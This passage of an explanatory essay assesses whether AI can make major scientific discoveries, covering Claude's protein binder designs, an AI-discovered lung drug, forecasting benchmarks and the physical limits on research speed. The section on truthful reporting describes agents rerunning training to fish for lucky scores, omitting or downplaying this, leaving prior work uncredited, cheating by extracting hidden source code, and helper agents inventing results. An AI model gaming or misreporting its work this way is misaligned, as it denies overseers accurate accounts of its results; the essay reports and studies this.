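In one version of the test, each model worked on 14 targets at once for 48 hours with a computing budget of $50,000, or about $3,600 a target. In the other, Mythos Preview had 24 hours and $10,000 for each target. The $50,000 budget paid for up to 12,500 hours on high-end Nvidia chips, and each $10,000 budget paid for up to 2,500. Horsman (2026) estimates in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that laboratory testing probably cost another $100,000 or more in total.

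Two companies, Adaptyv Bio in Switzerland and Twist Bioscience in California, made the proteins and tested them separately. Neither knew which model had made a design or how Claude had ranked it. They fixed each design to a surface, washed the target over it at several concentrations and measured how much stuck. The laboratories agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured.

Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets. The rate was 35% when Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, though it also had nearly three times the budget for each target. Of the designs Claude ranked first, 49% bound. The results varied much more between targets. For TREM2, a protein on immune cells, 72 of 90 designs bound, but none of the 90 designs for a bacterial protein called MBP did. The prediction programs had given the MBP designs almost the same scores as designs for much easier targets,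 so only the laboratory tests revealed the failure.

One of the harder targets Claude succeeded with was TNFα, an inflammatory protein that the arthritis drug Humira blocks. Several earlier attempts to design TNFα binders from scratch had reported no successes. Of Claude's 150 designs, 12 bound to TNFα, and all 12 came from Opus 4.8. Some also bound to the mouse version of the protein, which makes animal tests easier.

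### Did Claude beat human designers?

Adaptyv had already run competitions or hackathons on six of the targets, which allows a rough comparison:

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition designs that bound | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) | No |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) | No |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) | No |
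| Nipah virus protein | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) | No |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) | Yes |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) | Yes |

Adaptyv wrote that Claude had surpassed the hit rates of all the company's competitions, and that Claude's success rate on 15-PGDH was more than three times as high. The 15-PGDH comparison is based on one binder from each side.

The strength of the binding matters too. Biochemists measure it with the dissociation constant, *K*, the concentration of target at which half of the binder's sites are occupied. At a concentration *C*, the occupied share is *C* / (*C* + *K*), so a smaller *K* means tighter binding. When Adaptyv measured both on the same plate, Claude's best RBX1 binder had a *K* of 3.9 nanomolar and the competition's winning design had a *K* of 45 nanomolar. At a target concentration of 10 nanomolar, Claude's binder would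 be about 72% occupied and the winner about 18%. Pooling all the measurements of Claude's design raises its *K* to 7.0 nanomolar, which still looks better than the winner's. People made tighter binders than Claude did for the Nipah virus protein.

None of this shows that Claude is better than an expert. The competitions were open to amateurs, the entrants had different budgets, and Claude's reading list included results from four of the six. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) says that Claude can design binders "as well as (or even better than) leading human experts". Shanehsazzadeh's technical report says, more cautiously, that Anthropic did not run a matched test and does not claim that an expert with the same tools and budget would do worse.

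Anthropic also compared Claude's results with a typical hit rate of 10–15%, which it calculated from a public database. That figure is an average, and rates vary widely between targets and methods. A specialist design program, *Latent-X* (2025), had already achieved 10–64% with similar small proteins, and NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa*, a version of which Claude used, reports rates of up to 63.5%.

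Horsman argues that the real advance is Claude's ability to coordinate these specialist programs, which matters because they are hard to use. Claude's tools included RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, both from the laboratory of the 2024 chemistry laureate David Baker. Designing the binders was therefore a form of optimisation, in which Claude used methods that people had invented to search for better answers to a well-defined problem. Claude did not learn from the laboratory results, because the project ended when they arrived.

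The two laboratories tested only whether the designs bound to their targets. Nobody checked the structures of the designs by experiment or tested whether the designs change what a target does. Adaptyv lists several steps that any design would still need to go through before it became a medicine, including work on stability and manufacturing, and tests in cells, realistic tissue models and living organisms.

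Anthropic followed up in October with a project closer to medical use. *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes how a research model designed binders from a prompt and four follow-up messages. The same two companies tested 211 designs. A protein that covers the harmful part of a toxin might work as an antivenom, but binding alone does not show that it would protect someone who had been stung.

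### Reading a chemist's measurements

Anthropic's August report also described a chemistry test. A chemist who makes a compound has to check its structure and purity, usually by interpreting peaks in two kinds of measurement. Claude Opus 5 received a laboratory's raw files and a short request. It finished both analyses within 25 minutes and estimated the purity at 96.4%, close to the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. It also suggested a follow-up test that the laboratory had independently chosen to run. When it analysed the data from that test, it first reported that four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and corrected the number to two.

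Anthropic says the laboratory's own report took four days. Most of that was probably waiting, since the laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on work for each measurement of the first kind. Using AI for this would save chemists some tedious work, but the task is routine, and nobody learned anything new about chemistry. The crystals that Omar Yaghi's team improved with ChatGPT's help are a better example of AI helping to make something new, though that work was also optimisation.

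### A lung drug in its final trials

The drug rentosertib is closer to clinical use than any of the other results. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which lung scarring gradually makes it harder to breathe. A recent review, *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, notes that the approved drugs only slow the disease.

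*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* explains that one AI system analysed data on gene activity and picked out an enzyme called TNIK as a target. Biologists already knew of TNIK, but blocking it to treat this disease was a new idea. A second AI system then generated molecules that would fit into a pocket in the enzyme, and chemists made and tested them. Insilico Medicine says in *AI Meets IPF* that its AI tools have cut the average time from starting a project to choosing a drug candidate to 13 months, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years.

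The main trial so far, published in June 2025, was a phase 2a study of 71 patients in China. Doctors randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, alongside their usual treatment. The main aim was to test safety, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Patients generally tolerated the drug, and rare side effects included liver problems and diarrhoea.

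The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports an average gain of 98.4 millilitres for patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, compared with a loss of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. If the drug does improve breathing, it would differ from the approved drugs, which do not.

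But there were only about 18 patients in each group. AJMC reports that the 95% confidence interval for the placebo group ran from a loss of 116.1 millilitres to a gain of 75.6, so its average is uncertain by about 96 either way. If the other group's average was equally uncertain, the difference between the groups, about 119 millilitres, would be uncertain by √2 × 96 ≈ 136. The true effect could then range from slight harm to a gain of about 250 millilitres. Data on quality of life were largely inconclusive, and the researchers asked for longer and larger trials.

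Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose in a phase 3 trial of rentosertib. Phase 3 is the stage that normally decides whether regulators approve a drug. In 2025 the company acknowledged that no drug discovered with AI had yet made it through clinical testing, and rentosertib could be the first.

### How far this is from CRISPR

CRISPR gene editing is a good comparison because it also began as a modest finding. In 2012 Doudna, Charpentier and their colleagues showed that a bacterial protein, Cas9, cuts DNA at a place specified by a short piece of RNA. Researchers only have to change the RNA to cut somewhere else, so the same tool works on almost any gene in almost any organism. By the end of 2023 regulators had approved a CRISPR-based treatment for sickle cell disease.

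Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) describes a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that uses CRISPR to switch off thousands of genes across tens of millions of human cells. Its head, Iain Cheeseman, used to spend hundreds of hours interpreting the results. A system based on Claude now speeds up this work, and he says it regularly finds things he missed.

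| Result | Kind of finding | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's binders | Optimisation | Binding in two laboratories |
| Co-Scientist's leukaemia and liver drugs | New uses of known compounds | Cells in a dish and liver organoids |
| Co-Scientist's explanation of cf-PICIs | A mechanism that people had found first | The researchers' own experiments |
| Robin's ripasudil | New use of a known drug, with a possible mechanism | Human eye cells |
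| Rentosertib | New drug, and a new role for a known enzyme | A 12-week trial with 71 patients |

None of these findings has given other scientists an ability comparable to gene editing. The enzyme system that Claude found in September might eventually provide one, but nobody knows what it does.

A Nobel-level result can also be a single drug rather than a general tool. Tu Youyou shared the 2015 medicine prize for discovering artemisinin, a malaria drug that her team extracted from a plant used in traditional Chinese medicine. The discovery was in a sense a new use of a known plant, and the drug has saved millions of lives. A drug that AI discovered could reach the same level if it helped patients as much, even if the idea behind it looked obvious afterwards.

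Approval alone would not make rentosertib a Nobel-level result, since many approved drugs never come close to winning a prize. The phase 3 trial would have to show that patients keep or regain lung capacity over a much longer period, and preferably that they live longer. It would also help if blocking TNIK prevented scarring in other organs, because the discovery would then apply to fibrosis in general.

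The mechanism Robin proposed could be tested sooner. Researchers could remove the ABCA1 gene from eye cells and add ripasudil. If the cells still swallowed more debris, the drug must work another way. If the effect disappeared, they could increase ABCA1 without the drug and see whether that alone made the cells swallow more debris. They would then need to find out whether the ABCA1 pump fails early in patients with the disease, and whether restoring it saves their sight. If several laboratories confirmed all of this, Robin would have led the discovery of a treatable cause of one of the most common forms of blindness, and experts would have good reason to call that a Nobel-level result.

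## Whether AI can choose good questions and judge its own results

To make a discovery, a scientist has to see which question matters, think of a way to answer it, notice when a result is odd or wrong, and report truthfully what happened. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes did not have to choose the question, and they could use a proof checker to verify their answer. Most tests of the other abilities come from machine learning, where experiments run on computers, so slow laboratory work cannot explain an AI's poor performance.

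### Seeing which question matters

In *HybridQuestion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI and human scientists agree about what is important. Six language models, three American and three Chinese, each listed 100 breakthroughs of 2025 and 100 big questions for 2026. The models then voted to cut each combined list from 600 items to 100. A panel of 30 graduate students and 70 AI agents cut each list to 30, and 10 professors and 30 AI agents cast ten votes each on the remaining items.

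The researchers compared the votes on artificial intelligence using a distance measure that is 0 when two groups spread their votes in the same way. On the final panel, the distance between professors and agents was 0.209 for past breakthroughs and 0.352 for future questions. One candidate question, how to build common standards for testing whether AI is reliable in the real world, got seven votes from the professors and none from the agents.

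This is weak evidence that AI has poor judgement. On the larger panel that included the graduate students, the agents disagreed with people slightly more about breakthroughs (0.394) than about questions (0.370), so the pattern depends on ten professors. All the agents were copies of GPT-5 with different invented backgrounds, so 30 of them are closer to one opinion than to 30 independent ones. Professors also disagree with each other about the future, and it will take years to find out who was right.

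Anthropic takes a much more favourable view of its own models. People make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research, according to The Decoder. But that figure gives every decision equal weight. If a person makes the most important decision, which project to pursue, and an agent makes the next 99 about how to carry it out, the person has made only 1% of the decisions.

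Choosing a question also means guessing whether anyone can answer it soon. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested this kind of forecasting on 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The natural science advances came from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The researchers asked six models about advances that appeared after the models' training data ended. Some yes-or-no questions described real findings, and others described altered versions that had not come true.

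| Task | Result for GPT-5.4 | Result from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an advance will happen by a given date | 49.1% right | 50% |
| Pick the method that will make it possible, from four options | 79.2% right | 25% |
| Propose a method without seeing any options | 5.0 out of 10 overall, and 3.3 for similarity to the method that worked | – |
| Predict when the advance will become public | Typically 6.5 months too late | – |

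One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug acting on the same receptor as morphine could strengthen morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening the side effects. The result came out that month, but GPT-5.4 had answered no and separately predicted that it would come out in November 2029.

None of the six models got more than 52.6% of the yes-or-no questions right, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The errors in timing are less serious than they look, because every advance in that part of the test had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who sensibly allowed for long delays would therefore tend to predict dates that were too late.

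To check whether the task was possible, Wu and colleagues also gave it to people. On 100 advances in AI, with the same background documents, people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%. Some people may have had an advantage because they half-remembered results they were supposed to skip. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, but GPT-5.4, which was far better at picking the right method, did no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether an advance would happen. The test has not yet included the best models of late 2026.

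### Proposing an approach

Language models easily produce plausible research ideas, but the ideas may not work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites large expert reviews in which models' ideas often looked convincing but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out.

Owen and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, describe the best test of whether AI can find an approach that works. They wanted to know whether a model could invent a training method as good as a recent human one it had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on a graphics chip, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

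Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after adjusting for the slower training and excluding gains that Sol got by breaking the spirit of the task. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to use it but dropped it after several bad results. Neither matched the original. Both models already had the idea, so their difficulty seems to lie partly in making an idea work.

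These results are limited evidence. The test used a single target, SDPO, which is a published success, and nobody knows how many teams worked on the same problem, got nowhere and published nothing. A fair comparison would give the same chips and instructions to researchers who had never heard of SDPO, and most of them might fail too. Fable 5's result is even weaker evidence because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

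The AI company Prime Intellect found a similar lack of new ideas in a task with a clear score. Its agents had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, starting from a recipe that took 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, partly because they chose better experiments and interpreted noisy results better. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled ones people had already published.

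AI can produce new ideas under the right conditions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI surprised the researchers who built or studied it. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself for 40 days. It rediscovered corner openings that people had refined over many centuries, then replaced some with its own, which top players now study. Another program designed quantum optics experiments that researchers at first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed.

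Those results weaken the claim that AI can only rearrange what people have written. But they came from settings where a program could try an enormous number of possibilities and score each one quickly. Scoring a new training method takes hours, and scoring a new theory of Alzheimer's disease could take years.

### Noticing that a result is wrong

Research usually goes badly at first, so a scientist needs to recognise a failing approach and think of a better one. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents for this ability by giving them the main question of an unpublished paper, so the agents could not find the answer online. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the question, reviewed the agents' work.

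One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions are no longer reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days, with $3,000 of AI use and extra money for experiments. The reviewers scored the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

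The agents began well, with ideas similar to the ones the human authors had started with. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, got disappointing results and moved on to something less ambitious. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

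Both agents had evidence that their papers were poor. They had access to AI reviewers, and the one built into their setup never recommended acceptance. It also found many of the faults that the human experts found later, such as hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

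The study has several weaknesses. It covered only two questions. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. The agents had to hand in a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the logs.

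To address one objection, they repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent found a real dataset to work with, which was an improvement, but it made many of the same mistakes. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before it began to test its best idea properly.

Papers written by humans also get rejected, partly by chance. NeurIPS, the conference whose standards the reviewers applied, has twice had two committees judge the same submissions. A different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, so a narrow rejection would mean little. A score of 1 or 2 from a confident expert is harder to attribute to chance.

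The AI reviewers may matter more for the future than the failed papers. If they can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers, much as they now use proof checkers. These two cases don't show whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing them on strong human papers as well would show whether they can tell the difference.

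AI seems to be better at spotting something odd in the data than at recognizing that a whole project has gone wrong. The agent that found the repeats in phage DNA was not looking for them. In a more recent test, agents measure how a piece of material conducts heat, using a simulator that may be wrong about the physics without their knowing it. For example, it might leave out a glued joint in the real sample. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cope reliably with missing physics at their ordinary settings, but some slightly weaker models do so only when they reason for as long as possible. Agents in this test can check the simulator against a measurement, but they have no such check for whether a research direction has become boring.

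### Reporting the result truthfully

Both models in the Epoch AI test made their results look better than they were. When they could not improve their methods, they repeated nearly identical training runs and relied on chance for a higher score. In its notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out of its report.

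Suppose that a useless method leaves the average score at 60, and that chance typically moves each run about 2 points up or down. The best of ten runs will score about 63, and a reader who sees only that run will think the method works.

Owen and Bye also found that the reports described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the older work behind them. Astra likewise did not mention SDPO, although it had searched for the name in the code it was given. Little in the reports was directly false, so this kind of exaggeration is hard to catch without repeating the work or reading the logs.

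GPT-5.6 Sol has a record of taking shortcuts elsewhere. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol on its software tasks than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied behaved much better. The researchers read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. Seven of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand had expected cherry-picking. The agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Some helper agents invented or misreported results, five times in total, but the main agent caught every case because it had been told to check their work.

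The difference is probably not just between models, since Sol also reported a negative result honestly when Kirgis and colleagues tested it. The tasks differed in what counted as success. Epoch AI asked for a higher score, which an agent can get by luck or trickery, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would survive review and told the agents to double-check everything. If this explanation is right, laboratories can get more honest reports by changing what they ask for, but an agent that reports honestly in one setting may not do so in another. The risk of a dishonest report would then be greatest when a company badly wants a particular result.

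### Writing a whole paper

The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, tries to carry out the entire research process in machine learning. It proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, draws the graphs, writes the paper and reviews it. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers did not know which papers came from AI. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

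The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so acceptance was a modest standard. Three papers are also too few to show whether the system did better or worse than the people who submitted. If each paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, at most one of the three would be accepted about 22% of the time.

Zochi, a system built by the company Intology, achieved a stronger result in 2025, when a large conference on language processing accepted its paper for the main programme. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues warn that producing papers with AI is so cheap that a developer could submit many and announce only the ones accepted.

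More recent models are better at the everyday work of research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, including planning research projects, and judged it by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. AI had failed every task in a colleague's earlier, smaller trial. The average covers very different kinds of work, such as graphic design, so it does not measure how well AI chooses research questions.

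### Could a model discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis proposed a much harder test in February 2026, according to the Korean news report *DeepMind CEO*. The idea is to train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could work out general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. He offered this as a test of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at every kind of thinking. Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes a version with an earlier cutoff, in which a model that knows only pre-1905 physics gets the puzzling experimental results of the time and has to invent special relativity. Hassabis said current systems "clearly can't" do it.

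The two versions require different discoveries. By 1905, physicists had failed to detect any effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light, and Hendrik Lorentz had published most of the equations of special relativity. Physicists still lacked Einstein's interpretation, in which time itself runs differently for observers moving relative to each other. By 1911, Einstein had already proposed that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, so a model with the later cutoff would start with one of his main ideas. It would still have to describe gravity as the curvature of space and time, and find the right equations.

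General relativity works well as a test because the model could check its answer without a new experiment. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's equations accounted for the difference, and a model's equations would have to do the same.

Success would be strong evidence that AI can replace a basic scientific idea as well as work within one, though how strong would depend on the prompt. A tester who asks the model to reconcile electromagnetism with the laws of motion has already chosen the question, and one who supplies the most puzzling experiments has used hindsight to choose them. The model should also have to commit to one theory before anyone reviews its work. Otherwise, the tester could pick relativity out of a long list, as the chemist did with the battery's seal.

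Failure would show very little, because nearly every physicist alive in 1905 failed the same test.

The main practical difficulty is keeping later knowledge out of the training data. An 1890s textbook might be included as a 1920s reprint, with a new preface about Einstein. Library records often give the wrong date, and one leaked paragraph could invalidate the test. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a modern model, and removing everything doubtful would leave even less. A model trained on what remains might be too weak to do physics at all.

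Developers could make the model more capable by training it on exercises and worked examples, but modern people or AI systems would have to write them. Even an exercise that never mentions relativity can reflect it, for example by treating the speed of light as a limit. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1911 would be no better, because a model can draw on something it has read without saying so, as Astra's unacknowledged use of SDPO shows.

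Testers could look for leaks by asking the model about other things it should not know, such as the First World War or the structure of the atom. A correct answer would reveal a leak, though wrong answers would not prove that the data were clean.

Passing the test, like meeting Wolf's standard, requires more than producing a Nobel-level result. The citation for Einstein's Nobel Prize singled out his law of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and did not mention relativity.

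## How far experiments and checking limit the pace

Even an AI system with perfect judgement would have to wait for cells to grow and for patients to get better or worse. How much this waiting limits the pace depends on how much of a project's time goes to thinking, which AI can speed up, and how much goes to physical work, which mostly takes as long as before.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about computers with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest soon takes up most of the time. The same formula works for any job:

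speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets.

Suppose a discovery takes ten years, with four years of reading, planning, analysis and writing and six years of experiments. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, those four years shrink to about two weeks. The project still takes just over six years, so it is only about 1.7 times as fast. If the first part takes nine of the ten years instead, the same AI makes the project about 9 times as fast. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than two weeks in the first case and about a month in the second.

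Software development shows a similar pattern, even though it needs no wet lab. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Amdahl's law would give that result if coding became 2.8 times as fast and made up about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it.

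### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a project needs the same experiments as before. If AI also halved the number of experiments in the first example, the project would take about three years, making it 3.3 times as fast. Choosing experiments well can therefore save more time than thinking faster.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford tested five drugs for treating liver fibrosis, three chosen by Co-Scientist and two he picked himself. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked, and neither of Peltz's did. That is encouraging, but if two of the five drugs work, chance alone would put both among Co-Scientist's three picks 30% of the time.

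Better choices could help most in clinical trials, where roughly nine in ten drugs fail. Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who led research behind the diabetes drug Ozempic, expects AI to improve the odds by helping companies understand their drug targets better and design smarter trials (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*). Raising the success rate from 10% to 20% would double the number of new medicines even if trials took just as long.

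Knudsen made no promise about when this would happen. She and Amodei were discussing the chemist Derek Lowe, who thinks technology executives underestimate biology. Lowe uses the term "Andy Grove Fallacy", after a former head of Intel, for the belief that people can speed up the study of an evolved system the way they speed up the engineering of something they built. Amodei basically agreed that biology is messier than computer chips. Unlike Lowe, he hopes AI can make sense of the mess, though he said he could not be confident that it will.

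Amdahl's law also describes only one project at a time. A biologist who is waiting for cells to grow can start another experiment, and a company can run ten trials at once. This raises the number of results each year, and so the chance that one of them is at Nobel level, though it doesn't bring any particular result sooner. Money, equipment and skilled staff then limit how many projects can run at once.

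### More ideas than laboratories can test

A Google DeepMind paper, which draws on interviews with ten of the company's own researchers and engineers, describes AI agents as "conjecture machines". Agents have made hypotheses easy to generate, but testing them is still slow and expensive, and in most fields the gap is widening. Proof checkers help in mathematics, but even there Thang Luong, who led one of the company's projects, warns of "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them.

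If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and AI gives it 100, the other 90 have to wait. The extra ideas help only if AI also picks the right ten, as Jonah Cool hopes it will.

Scientists say such queues are forming. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent checking AI output, and a shift towards safer questions. That shift may be the most worrying of the three for anyone hoping for a Nobel-level result, because a shorter queue would not fix it. These are the scientists' own impressions, and most of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google.

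An OpenAI study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), gives a rough idea of how much people check AI output. In messages from 1,819 academic scientists, the scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. In a survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who have signed up for a ChatGPT research plan are likely to be optimistic about it. The most common reason they gave was that AI would help them finish tasks faster, and Amdahl's law limits that kind of gain.

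In biology, a single test also seldom settles a question. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. For example, if a drug fails to kill cancer cells in a dish, the hypothesis may be wrong, the dose may have been too low, or the cells may have been unsuitable.

### Anthropic's estimates for different fields

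Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to estimate how much faster each field could go. It draws on an analysis of about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026, a survey of 528 scientists, and a list of 7,262 research tasks in 34 fields, with estimates of how long scientists spend on each task.

Scientists use Claude little, relative to the time the work takes, for the two kinds of work that surveyed scientists considered most important, which are gathering data and coming up with ideas and hypotheses. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026) reports that gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounts for only about 12% of sessions. Coming up with ideas and hypotheses takes 7.1% of research time but accounts for 4.2% of sessions in ordinary Claude and 2.1% in Claude Code, its programming tool.

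The estimates of speed come from an economic model. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026) explains the main steps:

1. The researchers ranked the tasks by how well AI could do them, comparing two at a time.
2. They used the ranking to estimate how much human time AI could save on each task, from none to all of it. With today's AI, the total came to between 27% and 52% of research time, depending on the field.
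3. They assumed that a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30, and that saving one hour of human work takes 0.2 hours of agent time. AI therefore does $95 worth of work for $6, about a sixteenth of the cost.
4. They calculated how much more research the same budget would buy.

| Scenario | Computer science | Laboratory sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses today's AI wherever it helps | 1.96 times the output | 1.41 times (chemistry) |
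| AI does 75% of the non-physical work | Nearly 8 times | 2 to 3 times |
| AI does all of the non-physical work | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

The main reason for the difference is physical work, which takes 38% to 41% of research time in fields such as chemistry, biomedicine and materials science, but about 4% in most others. The limit of about 16 comes entirely from the assumed prices and would double if agents cost half as much.

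Amdahl's law reproduces the first scenario fairly well. With *s* = 16, saving 27% of the time gives a speed-up of 1.34, compared with the study's lowest figure of 1.35, and saving 52% gives 1.95, compared with its highest of 2.02. But in the third scenario, the law gives only 2.3 for a field where 40% of the work is physical, well below the study's 3 to 4. The model probably lets scientists replace some experiments with analysis. That is reasonable when a good simulation exists, but it makes the result depend on how often such simulations are available.

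The figures also measure research per dollar, not how soon a particular discovery arrives. A biologist may spend an hour starting a cell culture and then wait a week for the cells to grow. The study counts the hour of work but not the week of waiting, which also delays the result. A single biology project could therefore speed up by much less than three or four times, even if the field as a whole produced that much more.

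The study presents its scenarios as the results of assumptions, not as forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the model does not fully include the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of the hypotheses. The model may also miss a gain in research time. By the study's estimate, scientists spend 63.4% of their working time on work other than research tasks, such as teaching and reviewing. If AI did a third of that work, they could spend over 50% more time on research.

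Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial among social scientists who did not yet use coding agents, in which 400 chosen at random received two months of Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14% more data-based projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Scientists who had adopted such tools on their own did produce more research than those who had not, but they may have been more productive to begin with, a bias that random assignment avoids.

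The trial probably understates what AI can do. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, and free access increased AI use only modestly. Of those who received it, 42% used AI for analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Still, unlike the economic model, the trial measured what people finished.

### Cells, patients, instruments and reviewers

The causes of delay differ between fields, and so does the help that money or AI can give.

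**Growing cells.** Many human cells in a dish divide about once a day, so turning 1,000 cells into a million takes ten doublings, or about ten days. Experiments on ageing in mice can take two or three years because that is how long a mouse lives. A laboratory can grow a thousand dishes at once, but this saves time only if researchers don't need the result of one experiment to design the next.

Some clinical trials can finish sooner by enrolling more people. Suppose a trial of a heart drug has to record 300 heart attacks among people with a 2% risk each year. With 5,000 patients that takes three years, and with 15,000 it takes one. But a one-year trial can't show whether the drug still works after five years, or whether it causes harm that takes that long to appear, however many patients it enrolls. Researchers sometimes measure an early sign instead, such as blood pressure. AI might find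 better signs, but researchers would have to follow patients for years to confirm that they predict health.

Some discoveries depend on instruments that take years to build. The IceCube detector consists of thousands of light sensors frozen into the Antarctic ice. Its builders could drill only in the southern summer, so the work lasted from early 2005 to December 2010. AI might have improved the design, but drilling would still have been limited to the summer. Physicists looking for the Higgs particle also had to wait for a collider to be built.

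AI has made papers and grant applications easier to write, so reviewers have more to read. Google DeepMind also notes that good writing no longer helps reviewers pick out good work, and suggests letting them use agents for tasks such as finding errors. This could speed up review, since most of the work is reading and reasoning. But reviewers normally check a manuscript without repeating the experiments, so faster review would not establish that a result is true.

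### What self-driving laboratories can speed up

A self-driving laboratory removes the delays while people are asleep, busy or still deciding what to do next. How much this helps depends on how long the physical process takes.

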